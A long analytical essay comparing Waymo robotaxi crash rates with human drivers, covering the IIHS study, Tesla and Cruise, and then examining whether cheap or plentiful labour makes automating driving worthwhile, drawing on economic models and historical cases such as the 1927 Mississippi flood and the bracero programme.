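The researchers also have to count crashes the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo's data cover only its own car in a collision, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed. Dividing the number of crashes by all the miles driven would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

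By this method, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo had three, or 95% fewer. Waymo also had fewer crashes that injured anyone and fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, each by 82%. The counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

The reductions differ a good deal by type of crash, as the table of injury crashes shows.

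| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier impact | 55 | 23 | 59% |
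| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo has nearly eliminated crashes that a car's own driver usually causes, such as leaving the road or running a red light. Rear-end crashes have fallen much less, because even a car that avoids hitting the one in front can do little about a distracted driver behind it. They now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Teoh and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar result. They studied 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies have to report trivial bumps that ordinary drivers never mention, so the researchers read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They started with 977 incidents from all companies, dropped those that were not crashes on public roads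 or happened with a human driving, and judged 78% of the remaining 736 too minor to report to the police.

That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, including every case marked "maybe". The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68%. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often, which fits the pattern in Waymo's own figures. The study found only three crashes involving cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers.

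California's regulator counts any contact as a collision, however slight, so its figures look worse. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. If about a fifth of these were worth reporting to the police, as Teoh and colleagues found for robotaxis in general, the rate would be a little over one per million miles, close to the 1.28 in their study. Collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter, even though the cars drove more miles in the third. The rate per mile fell by about 40%, to the lowest of the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such data.

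### Objections to the comparison

Critics question whether the human drivers and robotaxis being compared used the same roads. The answer can matter a lot, as in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 from police reports for a wider region that includes Oakland, without correcting for unreported crashes. Against their benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in the region was still about 76% lower, though based on only five crashes, and its rate for all police-reportable crashes was 35% lower. Waymo's benchmark seems fairer because its fleet worked mostly in the crowded city itself, but the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

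Results in the IIHS study were different in other cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in half a million miles.

The IIHS study also could not adjust for differences in road speed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes hurt fewer people. Time of day may have the opposite effect. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) presents it as surprising that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. But nobody has figures for how many miles either group drove in the dark, and taxis do a lot of business at night. Crash rates are higher late at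 night, so if Waymo's cars drive more at night than human drivers do, a benchmark that ignores the hour probably understates Waymo's advantage.

Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate across all of Waymo's areas would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

Teoh and colleagues say Waymo's injury rate is low partly because about half of its cars in the crashes they studied had no occupants to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy with or without a passenger. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused injuries, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction.

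Another reasonable worry is that Waymo chose the method and profits from the result. Peer-reviewed journals have published its method, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is a better answer because it uses a different method and benchmark. It is not completely separate from Waymo's work, since it relies on the mileage that Waymo reports, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier co-written with Waymo researchers a checklist for such comparisons. But a company would find it hard to inflate its mileage threefold unnoticed, and the crash data come from federally required reports.

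Even so, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) qualifies its conclusion. The institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that beating an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers does not make a service safe. Waymo answers that such drivers are on the road, so the comparison shows what happens when its cars replace some of the actual driving. That is the right comparison for public health, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful, sober friend would want a comparison with careful, sober drivers, and nobody has good enough mileage data to make one.

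Waymo concedes that it has not yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. In the areas the IIHS study covered, average human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over 50 million miles and about six over 271 million. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes in its first 50 million miles is therefore consistent with both ordinary and very safe driving.

Waymo cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, instead of a count of deaths. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is weak evidence because it is a simulation by the company that built the software. The drop from 58 serious-injury crashes to three is much better evidence, since speeding and running red lights cause both serious injuries and deaths.

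### What still goes wrong

A robotaxi can do harm without hitting anything. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports the case and notes that such incidents rarely appear in federal crash data, so they do not affect the crash reductions that Waymo publishes. Human drivers also block ambulances, but no one has counted how often either does.

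The power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 caused wider disruption, as traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of such intersections. But at some of them, the software first sent a request for remote staff to confirm what it had detected. Waymo later said that so many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. Cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

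These cars handle a single dead traffic light easily. The company had planned for requests that arrive at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars send them at once. This kind of failure is hard to find by driving more miles on normal days, because each car may handle dead lights well whenever the others don't need help too.

Faults in the software can also affect every car. By July 2026 Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis because cars had driven into freeway construction zones, TechSpot reported. That was nearly its whole fleet. Construction zones may also explain why Waymo stayed off freeways for more than two months. A human driver who misreads a row of cones doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same, but if Waymo's software misreads one, thousands of cars may be ready to make that mistake. A correction to the software also reaches all of them.

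The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in 2026 after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One such crash does not change the statistics, in which Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. It matters because parents and regulators will ask whether this car should have slowed down earlier, and they cannot determine that from an average.

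### Tesla and Cruise

Tesla is pursuing the same market but started with driver assistance, which it has sold to private owners for years. It wants to develop that software until the cars need no driver. Critics of the industry recommend a similar order, in which an easier product funds a harder one. Waymo has said that this route leads to a "false summit". It did not name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interprets the remark as a criticism of Tesla. Waymo also maintains that cameras alone are not enough for a driverless car, while Tesla relies on them.

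Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a small number of cars. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each to monitor the driving, so the service was not yet driverless. By June 2026 Tesla was piloting a service without a monitor, according to InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026). In September it launched the Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals.

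The size of a driverless taxi service's operating area doesn't show how many cars a rider will find inside it, and a company can easily draw a larger boundary. Tesla can look well ahead of Waymo by area in Houston, where its boundary grew to enclose about 250 square miles in October 2026, according to Lambert, while Waymo's had enclosed 50 in September. The number of cars per square mile varies widely even among Waymo's own areas, from more than seven in Los Angeles to fewer than two in Phoenix.

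Driverless miles and the crashes that occurred over them would be a better measure. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to, so the researchers could not compare any other company with human drivers. The same gap affects Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Tesla may yet show that driver assistance was the better first market, but it would have to run a large fleet with nobody aboard to help and publish enough data for others to check the result.

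Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, got further than Tesla had by then but still failed. In October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit and dragged her, probably adding to her injuries. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations that month, and later settled with NHTSA over its failure to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and moved the work to driver assistance for its own cars.

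The crash data are some evidence that Cruise had wider problems. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 police-reportable crashes for its driverless cars in 2023, in less than a full year of service. Waymo had 16 that year over nine million miles. The researchers judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main cause in 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. That difference is small given how few crashes there were, and the study could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it lacked the company's mileage. Cruise also worked mostly in San Francisco, where driving is harder than in Phoenix.

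General Motors eventually gave up on driverless taxis, as the critics would have advised at the beginning. It did so because of the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition, so its exit is better evidence of the cost of the business than of whether the task was possible. But Cruise had experienced engineers, a rich owner and permission to operate, and still could not keep its service running after one terrible crash that it handled badly.

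### How hard the task turned out to be

Waymo's record shows that a computer can drive a taxi in ordinary city traffic, within an area the company has chosen, and injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Shladover and others who called the task extremely hard were right about how long it would take. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 2024 was the first year in which the cars drove tens of millions of miles without a driver. Waymo is the only company in the United States that has published a driverless record that outsiders can compare with human driving. Uber and General Motors spent billions of dollars on their own driverless taxi projects before abandoning them.

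Counting from 2009, early investors waited 11 years for a service open to the public in one city, and 17 years for a fleet of about 4,000 cars. A newcomer with today's methods would probably need less time, but it is fair to judge the early investment by how long it took.

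## Does plentiful labour make automation less worthwhile?

Critics of robotaxis doubt that replacing drivers is worth billions of dollars when drivers are so easy to find. The strength of this objection depends on what they mean by "plentiful", because plentiful drivers can also mean a large market.

### Four meanings of plentiful drivers

"Plentiful drivers" can mean that many people drive for a living, that drivers earn little, that few driving jobs stand empty, or that the supply of drivers is elastic, meaning it changes a lot when pay changes a little. These conditions often don't occur together. A city might employ 2,000 bus drivers on good pay and still fail to staff its early shifts, while its 200 museum guards earn little and every vacancy draws 50 applicants. Judged by pay and vacancies, the guards are more plentiful than the drivers, even though there are fewer of them.

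A large workforce makes automation more worthwhile because a developer can spread its costs over more jobs. Low pay makes it less so, since each machine saves less.

An unfilled job can cost an employer more than the wage. Suppose a quarry owns a truck that would earn $150,000 a year after fuel and repairs, and a driver costs $60,000. Automating the truck saves at most $60,000 a year if the quarry has a driver, but is worth up to $150,000 if it cannot find one. The quarry could offer $80,000, but it might then have to pay all its other drivers $80,000 too. A shortage can therefore last even when another worker would be worth far more than the going wage.

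An elastic supply of drivers can make automation more or less worthwhile. If more people want rides, taxi companies can hire more drivers at about the same pay, so human drivers never become expensive enough to make robotaxis attractive. But if robotaxis take drivers' work, drivers leave for other jobs instead of accepting much lower pay, so falling wages don't erase the savings from automation.

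### When does automation pay?

Automation pays when

N(w − m) > rF

where N is the number of jobs that machines replace and w is the yearly cost of employing one worker. The yearly cost of the machine that does the job, including its remaining labour, is m. F is the cost of developing the technology, and r is the yearly return that investors require. The left side is the total saving each year, and the right side is what the investors need to earn each year on the money they put in.

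In this invented example, development costs $30 billion, investors want 10% a year, and each machine costs $25,000 a year to own and run. The savings therefore have to exceed $3 billion a year.

| Jobs replaced | Yearly cost of a worker | Saving per job | Total yearly saving | Does automation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $45,000 | $20,000 | $4 billion | Yes |
| 200,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $1 billion | No |
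| 1,000,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $5 billion | Yes |

If drivers earn only $30,000 a year, automation is not worthwhile for 200,000 jobs, but it is for a million. The claim that drivers are plentiful is therefore a reason to automate driving if it means that there are many of them, but a reason not to if it means that their wages are low.

Rearranging the condition gives the lowest wage at which automation pays, m + rF/N. This wage is $40,000 with 200,000 jobs and $28,000 with a million. As the workforce grows, it gets closer to $25,000 but never falls below it. If a worker costs less than the machine, replacing more workers only adds to the loss, however cheap the technology was to develop. In the theoretical paper *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) show that some tasks could stay with people for a long time for this reason, even though machines can do them.

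Delay makes the condition much harder to meet. If investors spend the whole $30 billion at the start and the savings begin ten years later, a 10% return requires the investment to be worth about $78 billion by then. The savings would have to reach $7.8 billion a year, and they fall short in all three cases. Google spread its spending over the 11 years before its service opened to the public, so delay raised the required savings by less than in this example. Still, the delay gives some support to critics who say the money would have earned more in an easier market, and that argument doesn't depend on drivers' pay.

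The condition also assumes that the developer keeps the whole saving. If riders get half of it through lower fares, the saving has to be twice as large. Competition between robotaxi companies could push fares down until they barely cover the cost of running the cars, and no company would then recover its development costs.

Once the technology exists, F drops out of the condition, and automating is worthwhile for a company if a worker costs more than the machine. A market that could never have justified the research may therefore still be a sensible place to sell the technology. Low-paid taxi work, for example, could be a good second market even if it would be a poor first one.

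### When machines push wages down

So far we have assumed that the wage, w, stays the same however many machines arrive. In practice, drivers who lose work to robotaxis may offer to drive for less. The economist Shmuel San models this problem in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2020). In his model, a machine and a worker can do the same task equally well, so an inventor cannot charge more for the machine than the worker's wage. If the wage falls, so does the most the inventor can charge.

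The effect can be large in a low-paid job. Suppose the pay of the million drivers who cost $30,000 each falls by $1,000 for every 100,000 robotaxis. After 250,000 robotaxis, a driver costs $27,500 and each robotaxi saves $2,500, for a total of $625 million a year, which is the most the company can earn. If it adds more cars, the fall in pay costs it more than the additional cars bring in, and at 500,000 the saving disappears. The maximum is far below the $3 billion that the company's investors need, although the same workforce offered savings of $5 billion when pay was constant.

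Pay can fall further in well-paid work before automation stops being worthwhile. In the earlier example, replacing 200,000 workers who cost $45,000 each is still worthwhile if their cost drops by nearly $5,000, while replacing a million who cost $30,000 each stops being worthwhile after a drop of $2,000.

How far pay falls depends on what other work drivers can get. If taxi drivers can easily move to deliveries or warehouse work, few will keep driving for much less than those jobs pay. If driving is the best job open to them, many will accept a cut. The supply of drivers is then inelastic, and the robotaxi company has to compete with people who will keep driving as pay falls.

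*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models automation across a whole economy. In the model, automation first raises wages because the economy produces more. Wages can later fall if machines take over tasks faster than businesses build up the capital that keeps labour scarce, even while some tasks can still be done only by people. San makes the related point that an early advance in artificial intelligence that lowers wages discourages the next one. This could affect robotaxi companies if software took over much office work. More people might then look for work as drivers, and replacing drivers would save less.

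### Does scarce labour encourage invention?

The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input to production, such as labour, becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. The historian H. J. Habakkuk used the same idea in 1962 to explain why American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the 19th century. He thought the "dearness and inelasticity" of American labour gave employers a stronger reason to buy machines. His phrase combines two of the meanings of scarcity, since American workers cost more and were harder to hire in greater numbers.

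Robert Allen later made a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution. Wages were high in 18th-century Britain, so the spinning jenny and other cotton machines saved a lot of money there and spread quickly. They spread much more slowly in France and India, where labour cost less. According to the historian Mark Elvin, 14th-century China had an advanced spinning wheel for hemp, but cheap labour made it unprofitable, and people later abandoned it.

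These examples fit the theory, but countries differ in many ways besides wages, and scarce labour can also discourage invention. The economist Daron Acemoglu discusses this history in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010). He points out that a small workforce leaves fewer people to use a new tool, while high wages reduce the profits that might pay for it. In most standard models of economic growth, scarce labour slows the spread of new technology.

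Acemoglu found that the effect of scarce labour on technological advances depends on how a technology affects labour's marginal product, the output that one more worker adds. He calls a technology "strongly labor saving" if improving it lowers labour's marginal product, and "strongly labor complementary" if improving it raises labour's marginal product. Scarce labour encourages advances in strongly labour-saving technology and discourages advances in strongly complementary technology.

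Both kinds exist in the taxi business. An app that finds passengers for drivers makes each driver more productive, so it is worth more in a city with 10,000 drivers than in one with 100. A robotaxi does the driver's job, and once robotaxis serve most of a city's passengers, one more human driver adds little. A shortage of drivers should therefore encourage companies to develop robotaxis.

In one of Acemoglu's examples, technology has a level between 0 and 1, and raising the level moves tasks from workers to machines. The inventor chooses a level equal to one minus the cube root of the number of workers, so fewer workers mean more automation. At a wage of 4, the level is 0.75. If the government then sets a minimum wage of 5, a 25% increase, firms employ about half as many people and the level rises only to 0.80.

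Acemoglu shows that technology tends to be labour-saving in models where machines replace workers, but he does not claim that technology in general is labour-saving. He suggests that it may have been in Britain and America in the 18th and 19th centuries and may no longer be in rich countries. He also shows that scarce labour can speed up progress in some industries while slowing it in others. The theory therefore supports the critics on driverless vehicles, but it gives no reason to think that cheap labour holds back technology everywhere.

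### The Mississippi flood of 1927

A sudden loss of workers in some places but not in their neighbours gives better evidence of the effect of wages than comparing America with Britain, which also differed in other ways. In 1927, the levees along the lower Mississippi broke in 145 places, and water covered 26,000 square miles. Many Black farm workers ended up in relief camps controlled by white planters, where guards beat people who tried to leave. Large numbers then moved away, many to Chicago and other northern cities.

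Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. They compared counties in the same state that had been similar before the flood but had flooded to different extents. From 1920 to 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14% in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, and it did not recover. Black residents of flooded counties were about 14 percentage points more likely to leave their county over that decade, while white residents were not clearly more likely to leave.

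Farms in the flooded counties then mechanised more than their neighbours. By 1930 the value of their equipment had recovered from the flood, and by 1940 it was well ahead of their neighbours'. The flood added about one tractor per 100 farms by 1930 and four by 1940, and the gap had grown to 62 by 1970. The later figures are less certain because other changes, including the mechanical cotton picker, reached the region over those decades.

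Hornbeck and Naidu give good reasons to doubt that the flood led to mechanisation simply by destroying old equipment, which farmers then replaced with something better. Replacement would have produced an early jump that faded as other counties renewed their equipment, but the gap kept growing. Farmers also replaced the mules and horses they had lost, so they were not switching straight to new machines. Counties near other large southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed no similar change.

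Planters had tried hard to keep their workers, and farmland did not jump in value after the flood, as it might have if buyers had expected mechanisation to make farms more profitable. Cheap labour had apparently been worth more to landowners than the machines that replaced it. This supports the critics' view that cheap labour delays automation, although violence and restrictions on movement had helped keep these workers' wages low.

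The total population of the flooded counties changed little, because white residents moved in as Black residents left, but the planters lost their cheapest workers. The study is therefore better evidence about low pay than about the size of a workforce, though there are no county-level wage figures to confirm this.

### The end of the bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, the bracero programme let Mexican workers take temporary jobs in the United States, mostly on farms. At its height it supplied almost half a million seasonal workers a year. The American government ended it in December 1964, largely because officials believed it held down the pay of American farm workers.

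Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used records from government archives to count the braceros who had worked in each state. They then compared states that had lost about a third of their hired seasonal workers with states that had never had any braceros.

They first worked out what economic theory would predict for a state where braceros had been 30% of the workforce. Wages would rise by about 12% if farmers could change nothing about how they worked, and by about 3% if they could buy more equipment of the same kind. If farmers could also switch to machines that needed fewer workers, or to other crops, wages might not rise at all.

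Pay followed a similar path in both groups of states, and so did the employment of American farm workers. Clemens and colleagues could rule out the rise in pay that theory predicts without new technology, but could not rule out an effect of zero. They found that farmers had adopted methods that needed less labour and had changed what they grew. A farmer who buys a harvesting machine no longer has to compete for pickers, so wages need not rise. A labour shortage is therefore hard to detect from pay alone, because employers may automate before wages have gone up much.

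*History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010) reports that the California plant breeder Jack Hanna had been developing tomatoes tough enough for a machine to handle, and by 1949 was working with the engineer Coby Lorenzen on a harvester. Farmers began using it commercially in 1962. *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (Vegetable Growers News, 2016) reports that machines could harvest about a quarter of the tomato crop in 1965, the first year without braceros. By 1970 they harvested 95% of California's processing tomatoes.

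Hanna and Lorenzen therefore did much of their work while braceros were still plentiful. Losing the braceros made farmers want the harvester sooner, but it cannot explain why the harvester existed. Public money helped pay for its development, and opponents sued the University of California over this in 1979, as Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* recounts. Farmers could compare the harvester's price with the cost of pickers without having to fund all the research behind it.

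Scarcity did seem to encourage further invention. San counted 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing between 1948 and 1985 that mentioned one of 16 crops. Foreign workers, nearly all of them Mexican, had done 55% of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2% on tobacco. After the programme ended in 1964, patents rose most for crops like lettuce. Each additional percentage point of foreign labour before then was associated with about 3.3% more patents a year afterwards. The increase peaked within three or four years and lasted for at least 15.

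Patents for the two groups of crops had followed similar trends before 1965, and the result held when San used distance from Mexico to predict which crops had relied on braceros. The rise was larger for tasks that needed more labour, as one would expect if inventors were trying to replace workers. But 16 crops is a small sample, and a simpler statistical method gave an increase of only 1.5%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When San weighted patents by how often later inventors cited them, the same method gave a clearer increase of 2%.

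Farm values fell in the counties that had depended most on braceros, relative to other counties. As in Mississippi, scarce labour led farms to use more machines, but the landowners would have preferred to keep the workers.

### Ageing workers and robots

Workers can also become scarce slowly, as a population ages. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) studied industrial robots, which mostly do manual factory work. Younger and middle-aged people usually do this work, so it becomes harder to staff as more of the workforce passes its mid-fifties.

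Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries between 1993 and 2014 and measured ageing by the ratio of people over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. When this ratio rose by ten percentage points more in one country than in another, the faster-ageing country added about 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers, compared with an average increase of three over the period. Ageing explained about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. In 2014, the United States had 8.4 robots per 1,000 industrial workers and Germany had 17.1. They estimate that this gap would have been half as large if the two countries had aged alike.

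The result held when Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates, so robots could not have caused this ageing by, for example, driving young workers abroad. Ageing had no similar effect on computers or hand-operated tools, which suggests that companies were replacing a particular kind of worker, not just buying more equipment. Other national differences could still play some part, and 65% of the variation has other explanations.

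Total population matters less for automation than who is available for the work, because a country can have millions of workers and still be short of people for its assembly lines. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that neither population size nor slower population growth accounted for their results.

Countries that were ageing quickly also developed more automation technology and exported it. This fits the critics' argument, because companies can develop a machine where workers are scarce and customers will pay a high price, then sell it for less where labour is easier to find.

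### Development costs and the value of data

Historical evidence supports the claim that employers automate sooner when labour is scarce or expensive, but most of it concerns machines that already existed or that cost far less to develop than a driverless car. A Mississippi planter could buy a tractor from a dealer, so all that mattered was whether it cost less than the workers it replaced. When development costs billions of dollars, as it did at Cruise, the number of jobs the technology can replace matters far more, and a large market can make up for a fairly small saving on each job.

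Founders who favour quarries and mines therefore have good evidence about who will buy a machine first, but weaker evidence about which market could have paid for the research. A quarry-truck company can do well in a small market if it needs only a small part of the $30 billion in the example, but if it needs most of the technology in a robotaxi, a few thousand high-paying customers may not bring in enough to fund it.

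A first market can also be valuable for what developers learn there. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, doing a task produces data, and the data make machines better at that task and sometimes at others. A company may therefore be right to enter a market where it loses money if what it learns there makes the next market cheaper to automate. Farboodi and colleagues also show that companies can choose the wrong tasks from society's point of view, because they ignore how their data would benefit others.

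Either city driving or quarry haulage could be the better starting point for later automation. City streets produce recordings of cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans, which would help a delivery company more than recordings of an empty quarry road. But a quarry truck can start work sooner, and its owner can use the income to fund the automation of harder tasks.

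## Are robotaxis less attractive where drivers are plentiful and cheap?

Robotaxis compete with two groups of human drivers. Most drivers are unpaid and drive themselves in their own cars. A much smaller group carries passengers for money through apps such as Uber and Lyft, and can start or stop work on any day. Both groups are plentiful, but they limit what a robotaxi company can charge in different ways.

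### Unpaid drivers

Someone who drives herself to work pays no driver, so a robotaxi wouldn't save her a wage. She already owns a car, and one more trip costs her only fuel, wear and perhaps parking. A robotaxi fare also has to cover the vehicle, its cleaning and its remote assistance. Robotaxis therefore make most financial sense for people who would otherwise have to buy a car and would seldom use it.

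In a 2026 report for the Eno Center for Transportation, an American research group, Truslow and Higgins estimate that households that travel less than about 6,000 miles a year by car tend to save money by paying per ride, while those that travel more tend to do better with their own car. The median price of a human-driven ride in San Francisco was $16.95 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, an analysis of data from ride-hailing drivers. At that price, one ride a day costs about $6,200 a year, and a daily round trip costs about twice that.

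An owner might instead want a car that drives itself, though nobody yet sells one that can do without a driver. Its main benefit would be free time, which some people value more than others. Becker, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of vehicle automation and electric propulsion on production costs*, cite a 2017 British calculation by Wadud that put a money value on this time. Even with that value included, automation made a car more expensive overall for the poorer 80% of people, and only the richest fifth came out ahead, by 6.4%. Private self-driving cars are therefore less attractive to people whose time has a lower money value, much as robotaxis are less attractive where drivers' wages are low.

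### Drivers who come and go

Ride-hailing companies own few cars and employ few drivers. When it rains or a concert ends, the app raises fares, which draws more people to drive, and they go home when fares drop. Many drivers work only part of the day. Truslow and Higgins cite Californian data from 2019 and 2020 in which Uber and Lyft drivers worked four to five hours a day on average and gave 15 to 17 rides.

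The economists Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle studied Uber's changes to its base fares in American cities. When Uber raised fares, drivers at first earned more per hour, so they worked longer. Because of the extra hours, each driver spent more time waiting for passengers, and within a couple of months hourly earnings had fallen back to near their original level.

The same process should work in reverse when robotaxis arrive. Drivers would wait longer between rides and earn less per hour, some would quit, and the rest would get busier again. If so, hourly pay may recover even though robotaxis have taken a lot of the work, but human drivers will work fewer hours in total.

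But drivers may accept much lower earnings in the short run, because leaving is harder than joining for someone who has bought or rented a car for the job. A driver with four years of loan payments left may keep working as long as fares bring in a little more than the electricity costs.

Ride-hailing platforms can also accept less. A passenger's fare is split between the driver and the platform, so a robotaxi company has to compete with the lowest total the two will accept. If Uber keeps $3 of a $17 fare, it can cut the fare by $1.50 without reducing the driver's pay, or raise the driver's pay by $1.50 without raising the fare.

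### Who covers the busy hours?

Human drivers are most useful to a taxi service when it needs them for only a few hours a day. In an invented example, a robotaxi costs $100 a day even when idle, plus $5 for each hour it works. A human driver with a car costs $25 an hour and nothing when not working. The robotaxi becomes cheaper after five hours of work a day, when its savings of $20 an hour have covered the $100 daily cost.

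A city might need 1,000 cars for most of the day and 2,000 for four hours around rush hour. Robotaxis would be the cheaper way to supply the first 1,000. Each of the other 1,000 would cost $120 a day as a robotaxi and $100 with a human driver, so the company would do better to use human drivers for those.

Cheap drivers make this problem much worse. If a driver and car cost $10 an hour, the robotaxi saves $5 an hour and has to work 20 hours a day to break even, which it could hardly do. The electric Jaguars in Waymo's fleet can run for about six hours at city speeds and then need around an hour at a fast charger, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026). A car on that schedule can be on the road for at most 20 and a half hours a day, including the hours before dawn when hardly anyone wants a ride.

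Charging also takes cars out of service at busy times. Afèche and colleagues point out that robotaxis may have to visit a depot several times a day, even during the peak, and that Waymo's San Francisco fleet has relied mostly on one depot in the south-east of the city. In their simulation based on New York taxi trips, taking each car's battery level into account when deciding where to send it raised the fleet's profit by at least 10.5%.

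Waymo's prices fit this account. In San Francisco, its rides are cheaper than human-driven ones early in the morning, when its cars would otherwise stand idle, and its premium over them is largest at rush hour. Truslow and Higgins also report that in February 2026, people in Austin waited about 30% longer for a Waymo than for a human driver on Uber, and about 120% longer for a Tesla. The waits could be long simply because the fleets were still small, but these fleets also can't add cars for an evening the way Uber can add drivers.

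Truslow and Higgins conclude that robotaxis and human drivers should work through the same app, with robotaxis meeting the steady demand and people covering the peaks. They think this could last, citing modelling from the Yale School of Management in which robotaxis usually don't replace human drivers completely even when robotaxis have the lower total cost. Lyft, which would run such an app, paid for the research, though the Eno Center kept editorial control. The argument is sound for a city where driving at rush hour pays well enough on its own. It is less clear that people will keep a car ready for ride-hailing if robotaxis have taken the work at all other hours.

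### What has happened to drivers' pay

Gridwise compared human-driven ride-hailing in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the rest of the country from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Drivers' quarterly earnings in San Francisco rose 16% over that period.

Most of that increase could have come from the platforms. The median fee they kept on a San Francisco trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64, while riders paid the same. If drivers received the whole difference, they got about 11% more per trip. The rest could reflect more trips, longer hours, bonuses or a change in who was driving. For example, if one driver earns $9,000 a quarter and another earns $3,000, their average is $6,000. If the second driver quits, the average rises to $9,000, even though the first earns the same as before.

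Platforms took a smaller share of fares in all five cities, but a 6.9% larger share in the rest of the country. The table shows these changes alongside Waymo's June 2025 share of the ride-hailing market within its operating area, which Truslow and Higgins report for four of the cities.

| City | Waymo's share of rides, June 2025 | Change in the platforms' share of fares, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
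| San Francisco | 20.5% | −46.3% |
| Phoenix | 6% | −12.9% |
| Austin | 4% | −18.4% |
| Los Angeles | 2.4% | −3.3% |
| Atlanta | service had just begun | −28.7% |

The platforms gave up the most in the city where Waymo had its largest share and the least where it had its smallest, as they would if they were paying to keep drivers and riders. But Atlanta doesn't fit this pattern well, since Waymo started there only in June 2025, and five cities are too few to confirm the explanation.

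Los Angeles drivers have done worse. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites a Gridwise analysis showing that they have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Because they worked fewer hours, their hourly pay may not have changed, as Hall, Horton and Knoepfle's findings would predict. But Waymo had only 2.4% of the rides in its Los Angeles area in mid-2025, so robotaxis probably don't explain a large fall in drivers' hours or earnings across the city.

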